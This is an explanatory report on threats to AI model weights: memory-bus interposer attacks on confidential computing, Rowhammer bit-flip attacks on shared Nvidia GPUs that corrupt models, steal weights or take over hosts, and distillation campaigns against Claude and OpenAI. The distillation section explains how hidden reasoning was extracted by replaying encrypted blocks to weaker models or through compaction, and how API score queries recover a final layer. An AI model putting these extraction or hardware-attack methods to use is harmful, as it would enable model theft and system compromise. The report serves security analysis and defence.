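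### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel said the research did not change its earlier position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Both companies took the same view of DDRop.

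Nvidia had promised more than Intel and AMD. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on memory, among the company's goals. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and a device that a hobbyist can assemble with tweezers and a soldering iron is surely basic. But Nvidia relied on Intel and AMD to encrypt the CPU's memory, and neither company had promised to stop an interposer.

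Intel and AMD's position is reasonable for a well-guarded data centre. An attacker there needs both physical access to the right server and control of its operating system, and a large cloud company can give those to different people. It can also film the server halls and investigate any machine that goes offline unexpectedly. Confidential computing still protects the weights from the attackers the company faces most often, including remote hackers, other customers and administrators who never enter the building. Stronger memory encryption would make every customer pay for protection that most don't need.

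DDRop weakens this defence a little. Technicians routinely replace faulty memory modules, so a few minutes with an open server may not look suspicious. A guarded building also doesn't help if the key broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, because the attacker can use one at home. The broker has to check that the processor is one of those in the building.

Guards offer less protection if they work for somebody who wants the weights. US policy encourages American cloud companies to run AI data centres in partner countries. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, points out that local employees, operators and governments could all threaten the weights there, and that the weights are only as safe as the least secure site. The argument is strong because every site that serves the model needs its own copy. A government that can order a data centre to admit its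 engineers has all the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

When an adversary owns the machine, Intel and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks removes the protection the buyer most needs, because the owner already controls the operating system and has time to install an interposer. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on blockchain networks, some of which let anyone join with a computer that passes attestation. One of them, Secret Network, kept a single master key inside the protected area of every participating machine. The researchers extracted the key to one machine's protected area and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's private data.

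AI companies are moving towards a similar arrangement. Dell and SpaceXAI use Nvidia's confidential computing to protect model weights on customers' premises, according to Nvidia. An OPAQUE executive described the company's standard as protecting "the model from the customer". In these cases, the customer has the server in its own building. Most companies would not risk a lawsuit to steal a model, but a developer who counts on that is relying on the contract as well as the chip. A contract offers very little protection against a hostile government or a company acting for one. The attack costs less than $1,000, while the weights may have cost hundreds of millions to produce.

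### Fixes so far

The quickest fix is to check which processor is requesting the key. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to accept only processors confirmed to be in a secure data centre. An AI developer that rents from a few cloud companies could do the same fairly easily. Each company would list its processors, and the key broker would refuse all others. An attacker would then have to gain access to a listed machine instead of buying their own. But the developer would have to trust each cloud company's list and guards, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

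The developer must also make sure its connection goes to the machine on the list. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers could divert a connection to another machine after the attestation check passed. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The flaw affected the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

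A full solution requires new CPUs. To stop TEE.fail, the CPU would have to mix a new number into the encryption each time it wrote to memory, so that identical data looked different each time it was encrypted. An old value would still decrypt correctly, so to stop DDRop the CPU would also need to keep a protected record of which version of each piece of data was current. For a terabyte of memory, that record would be large, and checking it would slow every read. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so today's servers will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

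Designers could also prevent physical access to the memory. The GPU's own memory is already hard to tap because it sits inside the chip package. A tamper-proof enclosure like the one Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips could protect the CPU's memory too, if the enclosure were large enough to hold it.

Nvidia's latest product, Confidential Bare Metal, announced on 21 October 2026, addresses a different weakness, the hypervisor that a data centre's owner normally runs beneath the developer's model. The developer instead runs its model on a dedicated server in the data centre, and operates and verifies the whole machine itself, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). This should make software attacks by the owner harder, since TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software as well as its hardware. Nvidia says the arrangement keeps the infrastructure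 provider "outside the trusted boundary", which is true of the software but harder to accept for the memory modules, because the owner still has the server and can open it.

Vera Rubin could improve on this because Nvidia designs both the CPU and the GPU and no longer has to rely on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption. On its product page, Nvidia promises protection wherever the machine is running but does not say whether the Vera CPU's memory would withstand an interposer.

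## Rowhammer attacks on shared GPUs

A Rowhammer attacker only has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, whereas a TEE.fail attacker has to open a server and fit a circuit board. Cloud customers may legitimately share a GPU with others. The attacker's program accesses certain memory locations so often that data stored nearby changes, even if it belongs to another user. Researchers at the University of Toronto first did this on an Nvidia workstation GPU in 2025. By August 2026 they could use it to take over the whole computer, even with the error correction that Nvidia had recommended as a defence.

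### Why customers share a GPU, and what separates them

Many AI jobs are too small to keep a GPU busy. A company that runs a small model for a few hundred users may need the GPU for only part of each second. A cloud company can let four such customers share one GPU instead of giving each its own.

Customers can share a GPU by taking turns. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that common scheduling software gives each customer 250 milliseconds at a time, and that a customer's data can stay in the GPU's memory during other customers' turns. Customers can also run programs at the same time through an Nvidia feature called Multi-Process Service. A stricter arrangement, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides the memory hardware so each customer has separate memory channels.

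Without that division, customers depend on page tables to keep their data separate. A program refers to its data only by virtual addresses, and the GPU looks up the matching physical addresses in that program's page table. Nvidia's driver, the privileged software that manages the GPU, fills in the tables. A program cannot read a neighbour's data because no entry in its own table points to it. However, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPUBreach* that the tables sit in the same memory as everyone's data. If a program can change a bit in that memory without permission, it may be able to change a page table.

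### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell regularly. The RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, refreshes each cell about every 23 milliseconds.

The cells lie in rows, and the memory has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Each activation makes cells in nearby rows lose a little charge, which the next refresh normally restores in time. But if a program activates the same row often enough between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips from 1 to 0, or from 0 to 1 in cells where a charge represents 0. The weakest cell that the Toronto researchers found on their A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations, or one every 1.9 microseconds for a whole refresh period.

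Researchers have known about Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. GPUs looked harder to attack because their memory takes about four times as long to respond to a request and refreshes more often. But a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and together they can send requests fast enough for the attack to work.

The memory also has a built-in defence that detects rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000, it seems to track at most 16 rows in each bank (a section of memory with its own rows). An attacker can overwhelm it by accessing decoy rows.

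### GPUHammer: one bit and a ruined model

In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues tested three Nvidia GPUs with error correction off, examining four memory banks on each for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on the data-centre A100 or the laptop RTX 3080.

Eight flips is very few, but even one can be enough to ruin a model if it changes the right bit of a weight. The four banks on the A6000 hold about half a gigabyte, so the rate was about 16 flips per gigabyte, or perhaps 800 on the whole 48-gigabyte card.

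The models in the test stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. The exponent sets the size of the number, as in scientific notation but with powers of two. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, which is 14 in binary. The format subtracts 15 from this to get the power of two, so the weight is 2^-1, or 0.5. If the first exponent bit flips, the bits become 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. The same flip turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,311.

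A neural network repeatedly multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. If one product is 65,536 times too large, it dominates the sum, and the error spreads through the rest of the network. Flipping one of the ten bits that store the weight's digits is much less harmful, since it changes the weight by at most half.

The measurements fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues tried four of the eight flips on five well-known image-recognition models. Either of the two flips that hit the first exponent bit cut every model's accuracy to about 0.1% or less. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. In the worst case, ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other two flips hit digit bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

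The attacker cannot choose which bits are weak, so the victim's data has to be stored where a weak bit is. This was possible partly because the memory manager in the test immediately gave freed memory to the next program that requested memory. The researchers made 50 attempts per model with each flip and reported the most damaging one, though eight attempts were usually enough. None of the flips hit the first exponent bit of models with 32-bit weights.

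GPUHammer could sabotage a model but not steal it. The victim would also probably notice quickly that the model had stopped working.

### GPUBreach: from one bit to the whole computer

GPUBreach flips a bit in a page table rather than in a model weight. Each entry in the table contains the number of a physical page, which is a block of memory. Flipping a bit in that number makes the entry point to a different page, between 16 megabytes and 32 gigabytes away in the reported cases. This is usually useless to the attacker, but if the new page contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and make it point anywhere in the GPU's memory.

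Lin and colleagues again used an A6000 with error correction off. They found 34 bit flips in six banks, nine of them suitable for this attack. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours on average. After that, the program took less than 20 seconds to gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

The researchers then tried several attacks on other programs using the card. They captured a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. They also copied weights from a language model while it was running. In another test, they changed a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of the same five image models to about 0.1%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the cause, because they were intact.

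The theft of weights is the most relevant result for AI companies, but the card's memory limits how much a thief can take. MiniMax-M2.7, at 229 gigabytes, would need at least five A6000s, and a frontier model would probably need more. Companies that have trained a smaller model on private data and rent cheap cards to run it are more likely victims. The limits they set on outgoing data would not help much, because the thief could send the weights out through a separate account.

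GPUBreach can also take over the host, the computer that contains the GPU. When turned on, a standard protection called the IOMMU limits the GPU to the parts of the host's main memory that the driver has set aside for communication. But the driver did not check the length given in messages it read there, so a corrupted GPU could give a false length and make the driver copy too much data, overwriting the driver's own records. The researchers used this flaw to gain root access, which gives full control of the machine. They assumed that the attacker had already learned, by other known methods, where the operating system keeps certain data.

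Control of the host is especially serious where customers run their programs in separate containers. The containers share one operating system, so an attacker with root access can get into all of them.

Two other teams took over hosts through GPU memory at about the same time, but their attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU off. The GDDRHammer team, from UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, also found that the RTX 3060 gaming card was vulnerable, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. Sims added that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

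The Toronto researchers told Nvidia about GPUBreach in November 2025. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

### Why error correction can fail

Error correction would have stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair small errors. The ECC on these Nvidia cards can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two.

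A small code shows why it cannot reliably handle three flipped bits. Suppose the memory stores every 0 as 0000 and every 1 as 1111. These are the only valid patterns, and they differ in all four bits.

- If one bit of 0000 flips, the memory might read 0100. That is one change away from 0000 and three away from 1111, so the memory restores 0000.
- If two bits flip, it might read 0110, which is equally far from both. The memory knows that something is wrong but cannot tell which pattern is right.
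- If three bits flip, it might read 0111, which is only one change away from 1111. The memory "repairs" the last wrong bit, returns a 1 instead of a 0, and records an ordinary corrected error.

Nvidia's code uses far less extra memory and appears to protect each block of 16 bytes with one extra byte. But it has the same weakness. In the only triple flip the researchers observed with error correction on, the memory flipped a fourth bit and kept running.

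The protection therefore depends on flips being rare enough that two or three almost never fall in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made flips much more common. Earlier attacks accessed each decoy as often as the rows next to their target. GPUThor concentrates its accesses on those neighbouring rows, and exploits the fact that the built-in defence acts much less often than researchers had assumed.

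| Attack | Card | Error correction | Result | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | 8 flips in four banks | 16 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | 34 flips in six banks | 45 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | Off | 18,192 flips in four banks | about 73,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | Off | 18,756 flips in four banks | about 75,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | Off | 57,247 flips in four banks | about 114,000 |
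| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | Off | 94,389 flips in four banks | about 378,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | On | 94 errors detected but not repaired, 1 missed | – |

With this many flips, some blocks get two or three by chance. The four banks of the A5000 contain about 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes. If 94,389 flips landed on them at random, about 265 pairs would share a block; Lin and colleagues found 306 such pairs. Across all four cards, they counted 387 double flips and two triple flips with error correction off. The expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so there was practically no chance that two of GPUHammer's eight flips would share a block.

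### What an attacker can do with error correction on

Lin and colleagues could turn on error correction only for the A6000, which they had in their laboratory, because the company that rented them the other three cards didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the takeover works on all four cards with error correction enabled, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000.

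The simplest attack is to crash the GPU. On the A6000, GPUThor caused about one error an hour that the error-correcting code could detect but not repair. Each one stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, the card is unusable for more than five hours a day. After 18 hours and nine such errors in the same memory bank, the card reported itself as defective. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could cause these errors deliberately to get a replacement under warranty.

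Taking over the host is harder. Only one triple flip went undetected in the four banks, but it allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on, because nothing crashed and the GPUBreach method still worked. Double flips were more common, and 26 of the 94 were usable. The GPU detects double flips but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, which is long enough for an attacker to use a corrupted page table to become root, though only if the IOMMU is off.

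Error correction still slows the attacker greatly. GPUThor needs 1.1 minutes to find a suitable flip on an A6000 and take over the machine with error correction off, whereas the preparation alone took about four days with it on. An operator could notice the attack in that time, since a program that flips thousands of bits also causes an unusual number of corrected errors. But the GPU's count of these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

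### Which chips are at risk

All the bit flips in the three Toronto studies were on workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which came before Hopper. These cards use GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. The chips that train frontier models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, and nobody researching Rowhammer attacks on GPUs has flipped a bit in it. The Toronto researchers found no flips on the A100 or the A30, which both use HBM. They also found none on several other cards with graphics memory, including the A10, L4 and L40, which are common in data centres.

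These results don't prove that HBM is safe. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of memory on each of the additional cards, using patterns they had developed for Ampere cards with GDDR6. The memory on the additional cards may have a different built-in defence that takes a different pattern to bypass. Researchers with special test equipment have found that bits in an older kind of HBM do flip after about 20,000 activations. None of the three papers reports a test of an H100 or a Blackwell data-centre chip.

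The newer chips have more protection. Their memory has built-in error correction, and Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Data-centre chips from the A100 onwards can also limit a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder for an attacker to crash everyone's work. A triple flip could still get past their error correction, which is why The Next Web asks whether the takeover would work on an A100, though an attacker would first have to flip a bit on one.

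For now, Rowhammer is a real danger to people who share cheaper GPUs, but only a possible one to companies that train frontier models. These companies also usually fill whole servers with their own work, so they don't share chips with other customers.

### Nvidia's advice and what it costs

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers in July 2025 to turn on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. On the A6000, error correction slows AI programs by 3% to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. A service running on 100 cards would need up to 11 more to make up for the lost speed.

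Error correction is a reasonable tradeoff for protection against strangers on the same card, but the cloud company decides whether to turn it on, and its customers may not know what it chose. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026, in a notice summarised by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers. Nvidia advises customers to combine error correction with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how they share GPUs. It recommends data-centre products where security matters more. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This is true of the attack that uses double flips, but the attack based on the missed triple flip worked with the IOMMU on.

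The Toronto researchers go further and advise against sharing a card between customers who don't trust each other, according to The Next Web. This would stop one customer from reading or corrupting another's data on the card, but customers would lose the savings from sharing. It also wouldn't protect a host from programs run by its only user, such as a model or software package downloaded from the internet.

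Hardware partitions, such as MIG, are a cheaper way to separate customers. Lin and colleagues expected MIG to block GPUHammer, because the attacker's rows and the victim's would never be in the same memory bank. Confidential computing should block it too, since it gives a whole GPU to one customer. But GPUBreach corrupts the attacker's own page table, which a partition may not prevent. The GPUBreach paper lists the attack's effect under both MIG and confidential computing as unknown. MIG is also mainly available on data-centre chips with HBM, not on the workstation cards where the bit flips occurred.

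Nvidia could make the attacks harder on existing cards by changing its driver. The driver could keep page tables in memory far from any row that a customer's program can access. It could also check every message from the GPU before acting on it, which would block the route GPUBreach uses to reach the host. Neither change would stop the bit flips, which would require future memory to count each row's activations and refresh its neighbours before they lost too much charge. Stronger error correction could repair several flips in a block, but would take up more memory and probably slow the card further.

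## Copying a model through its answers

Someone who copies a model by distillation needs only an account, because they train their own model on answers that the developer gives to any customer. A Rowhammer attacker, by contrast, has to run a program on the victim's GPU.

### Teachers and students

Developers call the model being copied the "teacher" and the copier's own model the "student". The copier chooses thousands or millions of prompts that require the skills they want, such as repairing software. After training on enough of the teacher's answers, the student gives similar answers to new prompts, even if it is much smaller.

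CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model as a teacher that not only answers questions but also writes training problems, removes errors from existing data and grades the student's work. Grades are essential in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts hard problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has translated a large program into another coding language without breaking it.

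Much distillation is ordinary and permitted. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The dispute is mostly about distillation by competitors. With some exceptions, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build rival models, and Anthropic's terms are similar, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers has to hide its identity.

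### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through its answers on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
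| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

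The three companies got access through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. Its identification of the companies is believable, partly because OpenAI had told Congress something similar. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees got round its access restrictions and wrote code to collect outputs from American models. It is less certain that every exchange produced training data. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Some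 of the 13 million exchanges may have been staff getting help with their work.

In July, Moonshot denied that it had created a later model, Kimi K3, by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In October, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters about a report that their newest models relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a common technique and said they were willing to act on proven theft, according to Mediafax.

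The accusations have widened since February. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. In September, the three US agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the original three companies, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Some of the agencies' details are unreliable. For example, they say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

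### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Today's strongest models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This text is particularly useful for training other models because it includes abandoned approaches and corrections. American developers therefore hide it and show customers at most a summary. But the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. To avoid storing it, the developer sends it to the customer in an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request.

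Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that these blocks also worked in other conversations and often with other models from the same company. They could give a strong model's block to a weaker model, which was easier to trick into copying out the contents. The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They reported that between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length. All three companies have since blocked these attacks.

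OpenAI recorded 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, and linked the core of the distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. It did not say how many requests succeeded.

OpenAI's August fixes stopped customers from passing reasoning directly to another model. In October 2026, the security firm Xint disclosed a way around them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint used compaction, an OpenAI feature in which a model compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item. It hid GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning inside one of these items and got older OpenAI models to repeat it. The fixes did not cover compaction, because the same model produced the reasoning and compressed it.

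OpenAI closed this route on 23 October, three days before Xint published, and paid the firm $6,000. OpenAI has not publicly described the fix. Xint argued that the flaw would have allowed large-scale distillation, but it did not report training a model on what it recovered.

### Recovering part of the weights

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) queried several commercial models and recovered one layer of each model's weights from the answers.

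A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores from a shorter list of numbers called the hidden state. If the vocabulary has *l* tokens and the hidden state has *h* numbers, the last step is

z = W × g

where g is the hidden state, z is the list of *l* scores, and W is a table of *l* × *h* weights. The number *h* is the model's hidden width. It is much smaller than *l*: a Llama model with 7 billion weights has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

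Every list of scores is a combination of the same *h* columns of W, so the lists can vary in only *h* independent directions. For example, if a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, each list of three scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane through the origin. An outsider who collected a few of these lists could see that the points lie on a plane and conclude that the width is two.

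With a real model, the attacker collects scores for more than *h* random prompts, where *h* is the model's width. The first *h* lists of scores are typically linearly independent, and every later list is a combination of them. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the number of independent lists levelled off at about 2,048, the model's true width. The same calculation recovers W, the final layer's weight matrix, but only up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation, so the attacker does not get the exact weights.

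OpenAI showed customers the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let them raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time so that they appeared in the top five with a fixed reference token. They then compared the five probabilities and corrected for the boost to calculate the differences between the tokens' original scores.

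"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The attack also revealed the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the paper withholds at OpenAI's request. The paper estimates that extracting that model's whole last layer would cost up to $8,000.

The attack copies only a small part of the model. In the Llama example, W has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers. OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other defences, forbidding customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Honest developers would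 lose some control, since they use score adjustments to keep a model's output within a required format.

### How much ability carries over

The volume of text suggests that distillation can matter. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens to train its R1 model to imitate worked solutions.

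The companies' shares of the total differed greatly. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's own set. MiniMax's would have contained roughly 120 billion to 310 billion. The February figures are therefore good evidence that MiniMax could have learned a lot from Claude, but weak evidence that DeepSeek's models are mostly copies of it. However, token counts don't fully measure the value of the exchanges to DeepSeek, because it also used Claude for grading, where a short reply can be valuable.

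Experiments give some support to the idea that skills transfer. According to CNAS, Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular tests. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. The first version was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the second only on what a customer would see. The first usually did better after initial training. After further training, the first did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and the second did better with less. Hiding the reasoning therefore reduces what a copier gains, but a copier may still get much of the benefit from visible answers and summaries.

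Resemblances between models can suggest copying but don't prove it. When Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi K3 the opening words of Claude's hidden reasoning, it continued in a similar style, but a DeepSeek model did not. They wrote that this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. Chinese academics also got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A model could pick up such statements from chatbot conversations posted online, even if its developer never queried Claude.

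Sources in the Chinese industry told Reuters that its progress also came from better algorithms and model designs. A proper test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. It still argues that well-run companies wouldn't spend so much effort on something that didn't work. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show by how much. The US agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy goes beyond the published evidence.

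Distillation also affects how well export controls work. CNAS notes that the teacher model generates its answers on American-owned chips, which leaves the copier's own chips free for other work. Anthropic, responding to critics of the controls, says that copying at this scale still takes advanced chips. Both can be right, since the copier still needs chips to train the student model.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

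**Identity checks** make it harder to open false accounts. Anthropic has tightened them in programmes for schools, start-ups and security researchers, which distillers had often exploited. Honest applicants have to provide more documents and wait longer. The checks do little against a reseller who presents genuine documents.

**Limits on each account** are nearly useless by themselves. The February campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, and the July campaign against OpenAI averaged four requests per user. A limit low enough to stop these campaigns would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

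**Detecting coordinated accounts** is more promising. Developers look for shared payment methods, similar prompts, round-the-clock use and new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. But a distiller can spread requests across several companies, which would have to share customer information to see the whole campaign. Amazon's cloud service promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with model developers, according to CNAS.

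**Protecting the reasoning** has produced the largest measured improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict which conversations, models and customers can reuse an encrypted block of reasoning, and both use filters to catch extraction attempts. Anthropic said on 12 October that distillers were getting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company measured its own defences, and neither figure covers ordinary answers. Distillers may also have moved to an easier target, which would fit the report that Chinese developers trained on GPT-6 Astra.

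This protection causes several problems for customers. If a developer's program edits an earlier message, OpenAI discards the reasoning that followed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Some of Anthropic's customers have had to rewrite their software, and since 24 September the company has charged for certain requests that its filters block, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic puts the filters' false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could have several hundred blocked. Hidden reasoning can also contain secrets without users knowing. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 182 passwords, keys and other credentials from blocks of it that people had posted publicly.

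**Spoiling the answers** carries the greatest risk for innocent customers. The US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A wrongly suspected customer might pay for bad work and never find out why, whereas an open refusal would give them a decision to appeal.

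None of these measures stops someone from buying records of conversations that honest customers have already had. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies are buying such records.

### Is it theft?

Distillation is not illegal in itself. A developer can sue a customer for breaking its terms of use, but that is difficult when the customer used a false name and the company behind the account is in China. Trade-secret law, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding, is a poor fit for a model's answers because developers sell them to millions of people. It is a better fit for hidden reasoning, which developers do try to keep secret. The use of false accounts is the clearest wrongdoing, regardless of who owns the answers.

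The US government treats large copying campaigns as a security threat, partly because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign distillers. The next day, the White House promised in a memorandum to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. American officials raised the matter with their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July. China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers.

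Critics consider the American companies hypocritical. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that these companies also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. That weakens any claim that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as important to open models and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. A broad ban could also restrict American developers such as Thinking Machines, which reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

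## The Chip Security Act and the role of government

The Chip Security Act is aimed more directly at smuggling than the other AI chip measures Congress is considering. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in China or another forbidden country. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with Bill Foster and other members of both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version.

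### What the bill requires

The bill identifies chips by the numbers that US export rules assign to them, chiefly 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Its other terms have changed a lot. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) with its *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Huizenga offered in June 2026 for the annual defence bill.

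| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced AI chips under export control, and computers containing them | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern |
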